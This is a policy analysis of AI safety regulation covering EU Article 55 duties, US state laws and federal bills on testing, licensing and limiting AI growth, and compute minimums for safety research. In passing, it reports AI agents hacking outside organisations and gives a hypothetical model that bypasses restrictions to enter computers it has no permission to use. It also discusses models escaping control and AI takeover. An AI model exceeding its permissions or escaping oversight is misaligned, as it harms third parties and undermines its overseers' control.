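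The remaining differences are mostly manageable. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both California's and New York's deadlines, and one that passes the Illinois audit will have useful evidence for the other states. New York's ownership lists and fees are a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Costs would rise if states began to require conflicting safeguards, because a developer could not comply with them all by following the strictest rule.

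States can also reduce the duplication themselves. California and New York can both let developers comply with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that lack the staff for a separate system, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

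### A regulator that depends on a few companies

New York's charge protects the new office from some of the budget fights that affect CAISI, but it also makes a handful of companies pay for their own supervision. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings banks, shows why this could be a problem. The agency was funded mainly by fees from those banks, and its largest payer, Washington Mutual, provided 12–15% of its revenue. In 2011, a US Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008 but that the agency had failed to force it to improve. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

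A single AI developer could pay a much larger share than Washington Mutual did. In the example above, B would provide 60% of the office's budget if the department based the charge on AI revenue. But New York's system gives the companies less leverage. A savings bank could switch regulators by changing its type of charter, and its old regulator then lost the bank's fees. An AI developer cannot choose a different regulator for the models it operates in New York, and it would have to give up customers there to escape the charge. If one company did leave, the others would have to cover the office's costs. Under equal shares, the other two would each pay $6 million instead of $4 million, and the office would still receive $12 million.

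Fees only partly explain the Office of Thrift Supervision's failure. Congress sets the Securities and Exchange Commission's budget, yet the commission also did not restrain the large investment banks it supervised before the 2008 crisis. Regulators can become too close to an industry because they rely on it for information or hope to work there later. AI regulators will face both pressures however the state funds them.

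The more likely problem in New York is pressure to keep the office small. Developers could dispute its costs or lobby the state against a larger budget, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they objected to waste or to closer scrutiny. A budget set several years ahead, with a published formula for dividing it, would give developers fewer chances to dispute or lobby against it.

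## The European Union's duty to reduce systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models create, regardless of what the developers commit to in their own safety plans. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce this duty through its AI Office since August 2026. It is not yet clear how much more the Act will require than the American state laws do, because developers still propose their own risk limits and the Commission has not ruled on whether those limits are strict enough.

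### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, defines a systemic risk as one that arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the state laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

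Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a model can qualify as posing systemic risk in two ways. It can match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

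The European threshold is a tenth of the states', so it probably covers many of the advanced Claude models that the state laws miss. But it will also cover more and more models well behind the frontier. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for developers assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt most of those models, but also some of the best ones. A better option, which the experts also suggest, is to give developers a quick way to show that a model is not among the most advanced.

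### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and other security breaches.

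Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" systemic risk, so a developer could follow its plan perfectly and still break the law because the plan left a serious risk in place. Under a duty only to publish and follow a plan, that developer would have complied. The Act does not say how small the remaining risk must be.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

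The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems but not the systemic-risk duties. The high-risk duties will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. They depend on what a system is for, so a tool that screens job applicants can be high-risk even if it runs on a modest model. The systemic-risk duties apply to a frontier model however its customers use it.

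### One risk from start to finish: biological weapons

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It sets out steps for dealing with systemic risks, such as the risk that a model might help a beginner make a biological weapon.

The developer must assess this danger because every company that signs must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then write scenarios for each risk. For this danger, a scenario might involve someone with basic laboratory training who asks the model why an experiment keeps failing.

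Next, the developer analyses the risk. It collects evidence from sources such as scientific papers and experts, and it tests the model. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to bring out dangerous abilities. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model already judged safe or the developer has searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and it can use words such as "moderate" instead of a percentage.

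The developer compares the result with acceptance criteria, which are its own rules for how much risk is tolerable. For biological weapons, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests.

An invented example shows why the margin matters. A developer decides that it will add safeguards if the model raises beginners' success rate on a laboratory task by 15 percentage points. It runs a trial with 100 people in each group, and 42% succeed with the model compared with 30% without it. The increase is 12 points, but the 95% margin of error is

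1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) = 13 points.

The true increase could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 25 points, so a developer using a sensible margin would add safeguards even though 12 is below 15. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 700 people in each group.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or restrict it to approved users. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. If the model is already on sale, the developer may have to withdraw or recall it.

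The developer must also protect the model's weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards. At a minimum, its security must stop a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, and the Code lets the developer decide whether to expect such an attack.

The developer must send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. The office receives it unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, while the public sees at most a summary. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion, and it includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer does not need the office's approval to release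 the model. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if an incident undermines the report's reasoning.

If something goes wrong later, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Days to report after learning of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
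| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The Claude break-ins of 2026 probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident, but they look much more like a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code.

### Companies inside and outside the Code

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. In July 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

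A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it has to design its own process and persuade officials that it works. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not conclusively prove it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage produces the larger figure for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. For a company with a full year of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the limit would be

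3% × $68 billion = $2.0 billion,

or about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can also face a fine for refusing to provide information or allow an evaluation. Previously, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, but the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos.

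So far the Commission has mainly requested information, and it has not announced any fines under these rules. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

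*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. These incidents may become the first hard case under the EU's rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

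Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research places such tests outside the Commission's authority. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. Article 55 partly supports her view, since it names risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But if the lawyers are right, the Act, the strictest of these laws, would not apply during the tests in which the best-known accidents happened. California and New York at least require developers to assess the risks of using unreleased models internally.

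The AI Office is also understaffed. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also called for much higher pay and faster hiring, as at Britain's AI Security Institute.

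### What compliance costs

There is little public evidence on what these duties cost. The Code offers one clue, which is that at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. If a developer ran three evaluations for each of the four risks, with five people on each, the work would take

12 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 working days,

or about five person-years. At $500,000 per person-year, that is $2.6 million for each model. Computing power, outside evaluators and better security could multiply the bill. But even $50 million a year would be only 0.07% of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate, and large developers already did much of this work before the law required it.

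Delaying a release could cost more than the tests. Suppose Europe provides a quarter of Anthropic's sales and a new model would raise sales by 5%. Releasing the model in Europe a month late would then cost about $71 million in sales. A developer can avoid some of that delay by testing during training. The law is also meant to delay some releases, namely those of models whose risks are unacceptable.

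There is no well-documented case of a developer withholding a model from Europe because of the systemic-risk duties. The best-known delays began before those duties applied and involved other rules. In 2024, Apple postponed its AI features in the EU and blamed competition law, while Meta held back some models because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases show that companies will keep products out of Europe, but they provide little evidence about the effect of Article 55.

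### Whether the rules burden European industry

Critics worry that the rules will hold back European companies that are already behind their American rivals. Most European companies use AI models rather than build the most advanced ones, so they do not have these duties. American developers must also comply if they want to sell in Europe. Mistral AI is the only European signatory that Lawfare names.

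The objection is stronger for a company like Mistral, because much of the cost is the same whatever a developer's size. The $50 million that would be a small expense for Anthropic would take a tenth of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. The Code lets small and medium-sized developers submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. A model that is no riskier than one already judged safe also needs less testing. But to qualify for this, the developer must know a lot about how the safe model works, which is difficult if a rival built it and keeps the details secret.

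*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's argument that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Regulation may make cautious customers such as banks and hospitals more willing to buy AI, but nobody has shown that the extra sales would cover a smaller developer's costs of complying. The best way to protect European start-ups is to limit the duties to models near the frontier.

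### Whether developers still set the standard

The Code lets each developer choose how much risk to accept, so it seems to share the main weakness of the state laws. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot adjust them to suit a model that is ready for sale. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will take.

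Those replies are only partly convincing, because a developer can choose a lenient limit in advance or relax it between models. The better reply is that the Commission can challenge the limit itself. In the earlier example, two developers' models helped beginners equally, but only the developer with the stricter limit had broken a state law. The Commission could tell the other developer that its limit does not "mitigate" the risk and order it to add safeguards.

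The Code also requires each safety framework to be at least state of the art. If one developer adopts a stricter method that works, its rivals may have to match it, which would weaken the incentive to cut corners to get ahead. But the standard could stay low if all the leading developers chose lenient limits.

Much therefore depends on how willing the Commission is to overrule a developer's judgement. It would have to defend its decision in court without a numerical limit in the law to support it. The largest developers are also American, and Stan notes that the United States has threatened tariffs. The Commission could make such decisions easier by publishing the weakest limit it will accept for each of the four risks. It can already compare developers' limits, because every signatory must give the AI Office its full framework.

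## Federal bills that would let the US government set standards and block models

The US government has already forced a developer to take AI models off the market, but Congress has not passed a law defining when a model is too dangerous to sell. Three proposals from late 2026 would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block models. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens when the results are unclear. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, could also limit how fast AI improves, but most of its duties would not start until 18 months after it became law.

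### What the government does now

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

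Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates this sharp change of direction to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking ability. Until then, the Trump administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

The White House now wants outside checks too. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

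The executive branch can act within days, which Congress rarely does. But a developer cannot know in advance what would get its model blocked, and outsiders cannot tell whether safety was the real reason for a block. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework. A future president could also drop the arrangement without a vote.

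### The three proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. That version would have allowed officials to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Trahan's November revision counts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself, as a catastrophic risk. Private "independent verification organisations" would evaluate the models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

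Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would create a full licensing system in which developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praises the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only a law could make every company accept them.

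The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

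Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which would make blocking a model much harder:

| Proposal | Who tests | What the model must satisfy | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The government |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval before release | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE | Government evaluators | Government safety standards | The commerce secretary |
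| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No government safety standard | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

### One model under each bill

Suppose testers give a new model 1,000 simulated office tasks. In four, it bypasses a restriction and enters a computer it has no permission to use. The developer replies that its monitoring would catch such behaviour in real use.

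Under SAFE, government evaluators would find the problem before the developer's own staff started to rely on the model. If the official standard allowed at most one such failure per 1,000 tasks, the model would fail, and the developer would have to repair it or strengthen its safeguards. Testers would then need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the repaired model met the standard. If the developer tried to release a model that hadn't met the standard, the commerce secretary could block the release.

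Under MONITOR, an outside organisation would do the testing and the regulator would decide whether to approve release. Officials who doubted the developer's monitoring could withhold approval until the developer persuaded them. Since the approval concerns release, the company might be able to keep using the model for its own research in the meantime.

Under FRONTIER, an outside organisation could find the same four failures, but those failures would not breach any federal safety standard. The model could go on sale unless the government decided it was dangerous enough to block. Officials would have to justify blocking it with no published limit to cite.

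When the evidence is unclear and officials do nothing, MONITOR therefore keeps a model off the market and FRONTIER lets it on. Which is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%, a month's delay at the third-quarter rate would cost the company

5% × $68 billion ÷ 12 = $283 million

in sales. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worth that much when it lowers the chance of one by about 0.03 percentage points. Customers would lose something too, but even if the full cost were ten times as high, a cut of 0.3 points would justify it. That favours requiring approval for models that are clearly more capable than any before them. For a model no more capable than ones already on sale, the possible reduction in risk is much smaller, and a licence would mostly add delay.

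### Who pays for accidents and for tests

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In a case like the Mythos 5 break-in, the security vendor whose database the model entered could seek compensation from the developer. Today, a victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Under SAFE, the victim would instead have to show what the model did, which would be easier.

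Under the rule, a developer could still argue that its AI agent did what the customer intended if, for example, the customer told the agent to get some data "whatever it takes" and it hacked into a competitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed another proposed framework and concluded that liability for severe harm would give the framework's other duties real consequences, but that turning the principle into a workable standard was the hardest part.

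Liability is more useful against small break-ins than against catastrophes, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay for the damage. A power to block models would let the government act before the harm happens.

FRONTIER's predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, relied on fines. The draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is the same as California's maximum and small compared with a leading developer's revenue.

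The choice of tester also affects who pays for the tests. Private evaluators usually charge the companies they examine, while government evaluators need money from Congress or from a charge on developers like New York's. If the government placed 20 evaluators in each of five companies at $400,000 a person, including overheads, the cost would be

5 × 20 × $400,000 = $40 million a year,

nearly four times CAISI's present budget. Divided equally, it would be $8 million per company, which none of the leading developers would find hard to pay.

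### Limiting how fast AI improves

Under SAFE, CAISI could regulate the development process as well as individual models. It could require developers to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models, and it could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

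Such a limit would also address the race between American developers, because it would apply to all of them. Many people in the industry want something similar. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A smaller bill responding to the statement would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves.

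Inputs such as compute are the easiest thing to limit, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. If a rule let training compute double each year and better methods made each unit three times as productive, effective compute would grow by a factor of

2 × 3 = 6

a year. To hold that growth to a factor of two, developers would have to cut their actual compute by a third every year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms, rather than more compute, have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a limit on compute alone would miss much of the progress.

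Limiting capabilities directly requires a way to measure them. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

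To calculate perplexity, a tester has the model predict each token of a text in turn and records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number, changes smoothly as models improve and does not depend on anyone's choice of exam questions.

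Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The limit would apply in the same way to two models that predict text equally well, even if one were far better at hacking because its developer had rewarded it for successful attacks.

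Anthropic has an interest in which measure is chosen, since one that is unfavorable to its models could hold it back more than its rivals. But the criticism is valid for any single score. CAISI could combine several tests of hacking, biology and AI research, and keep some of the tasks secret so that developers could not train for them. Building these tests would take time, and a regulator that imposed a limit before they were ready might slow harmless progress and miss dangerous progress.

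### Anthropic's narrower draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

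The numbers resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, including unlikely ones. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to limit when the government can act, and it adds the word "imminent". A model with a 2% chance of helping someone kill a million people would cause 20,000 deaths on average, but a judge might decide that a 2% chance was not imminent. The draft's list also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 includes.

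Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models, and would have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Bullock's prediction that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

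The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

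The model with four failures in 1,000 tasks would probably stay on sale under this draft. Its evaluators might not regard simulated break-ins as an imminent threat to 50 lives, in which case they would not have to report them within 72 hours.

The draft has some advantages. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of it, thinks it improves on the July version of FRONTIER in its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. A judge is also harder for a president to pressure than an official the president can dismiss. Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected policies it had openly advocated since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

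### Losing ground to China

A US law cannot slow Chinese developers. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Chinese companies already produce models near the frontier. If American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, the danger from uncontrolled AI might not fall, and Chinese models would eventually overtake American ones. LawAI concludes that any practical plan for slowing AI needs a policy on China.

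The objection is much weaker against testing than against a limit on growth. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If every new model has to wait a month for approval while its developer works on the next one, the lead falls to five months and stays there. But if a limit halves the speed of American progress while China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year.

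Testing could protect the US lead if it made American companies improve their security, because a stolen model gives a competitor months of progress at once. A growth limit is harder to defend without an agreement with China, or at least some way to slow Chinese developers. The case for a limit is strongest if the next step is too dangerous for anyone to take, because a country would gain little from being the first to build a system it couldn't control. SAFE lets CAISI set limits but does not specify their level, so CAISI could take Chinese progress into account.

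### Political misuse

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company it dislikes. Anthropic has already had to withdraw two models on the government's orders, and Hashim interprets Anthropic's draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. This risk is greatest under a licensing system such as MONITOR, because an official can harm a company just by not answering its application.

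The danger would remain if Congress did nothing, because the administration has already used export controls against a developer. A law could give companies more protection than they have now by requiring published standards, written reasons and a quick decision. The sponsors of SAFE promise "due process" and say its emergency power is for "serious and immediate danger".

The proposals also differ on whether a court rules before or after the government blocks a model. Anthropic's proposal would require the government to win in court first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate plan that Senate negotiators discussed in September. Under that plan, the government could block a model's release, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. A compromise would let the commerce secretary block a model for 30 days and require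 a judge's approval for any longer ban. A baseless order would then block a model for a month at most, while a dangerous model would stay off the market during the case.

### Whether officials can judge a model

A government with too few experts may approve dangerous models or delay safe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement to pass a test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. CAISI would struggle to keep up on its present budget.

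Supporters of FRONTIER see private evaluators as the solution. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, told Capitol Releases that technology moves faster than any law and that a competitive market of independent verifiers could keep up with it. Private firms can pay more and hire faster. But if developers choose and pay them, as in Illinois, they may be lenient, and the government needs its own experts to notice when they are. The June draft would have had CAISI license the verifiers, a better safeguard than letting them certify themselves.

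Only about five laboratories lead frontier AI development, which makes direct government testing more practical than it would be in most industries. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few laboratories, government tests could be faster and more independent than a private system built from nothing. But developers would have to trust officials with their secrets, and the technology trade group NetChoice has already objected that the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk.

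Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding standards set by the government, not the companies, and for mandatory independent audits. Of the three bills, SAFE comes closest to that request. It would also require the most expertise, because officials would have to write the standards as well as run the tests.

### An 18-month wait

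The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Hashim reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If it does, the bill's limits on automated research would come too late to prevent it.

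The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards that can survive a challenge in court. Rushed standards could be too vague to enforce. But some duties don't depend on the standards, so Congress could require developers to admit evaluators and report automated research within three months, and leave the full 18 months for the formal standards. The evaluators' early findings would also help CAISI write better standards.

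Without such changes, the emergency power would be the only new protection for a year and a half. It would be of limited use if officials had no evaluators to tell them an emergency existed.

### State laws and the prospects in Congress

Preemption has divided supporters of federal rules all year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed until then, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July version of FRONTIER would still override state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The company's head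 of federal affairs has since said that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough".

None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Developers would still face different rules in different states, but a federal law that is hard to amend could soon be out of date, and states can act before Congress updates it. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

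FRONTIER may have lost some Republican support by giving up preemption. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December. SAFE, which Maloy backs, is the only one of the three with support from both parties, but it is still a discussion draft.

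The Senate negotiations over a separate bill involve more powerful members, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but it would also override state AI laws. In October a deal still appeared a long way off.

Like the tax bills, any of these three bills that has not passed by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help all three get hearings. Each bill will still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so one without substantial Republican support is unlikely to become law soon.

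## Requiring developers to spend computing power on safety research

A government could make developers pay for safety research by requiring them to use a minimum share of their compute for it. The money would never pass through a treasury, so Congress could not divert it, and the research would take place at the companies that have the newest models. Neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act sets such a minimum. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates that extra compute for safety could remove about half the danger from a period of rapid AI progress. That result assumes that safety research works well and that inspectors can distinguish it from work that makes models more capable.

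### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on research into controlling AI much smarter than people. About six people familiar with its short-lived Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI later said it was upholding the commitment, which it took to include safety work outside the team.

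The loose wording made the pledge hard to check. One person said OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz. The words "to date" mattered even more, because they fixed the amount of compute pledged even if OpenAI's total grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its total doubled every year, a team with a fixed 20 units would have 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. A legal minimum would therefore have to be a share of the developer's current compute, and the law would have to define what counts as safety research.

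### From a pledge to a legal minimum

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Applied to compute, that is less than a third of a developer's total, because developers also use compute to serve customers. If research of every kind takes 55% of the total, a third of it is about 18%. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week of 2026, so it would have to raise that share more than fivefold to reach a third.

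In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a more detailed plan, *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wants to slow AI progress as well as pay for safety. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They could meet part of the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits.

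These strict shares would apply from about when AI can fully automate software engineering, for which members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030. Until then, they would try out a minimum safety share of 5–20%. They also considered a temporary pause, a ceiling on risk, and a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a follow-up on the group's blog, proposes capping the share of compute used for capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In its example, the share of compute that improves capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while research that does not improve capabilities rises from 4% to only 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay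 an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting arrangement.

### What a minimum would cost

Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion at an annual rate. Moving a tenth of its compute into safety research would be worth

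10% × $22 billion = $2.2 billion a year,

which is four times what the main foundations gave to the whole field in 2025 and slightly more than Anthropic would owe under Casar's token tax.

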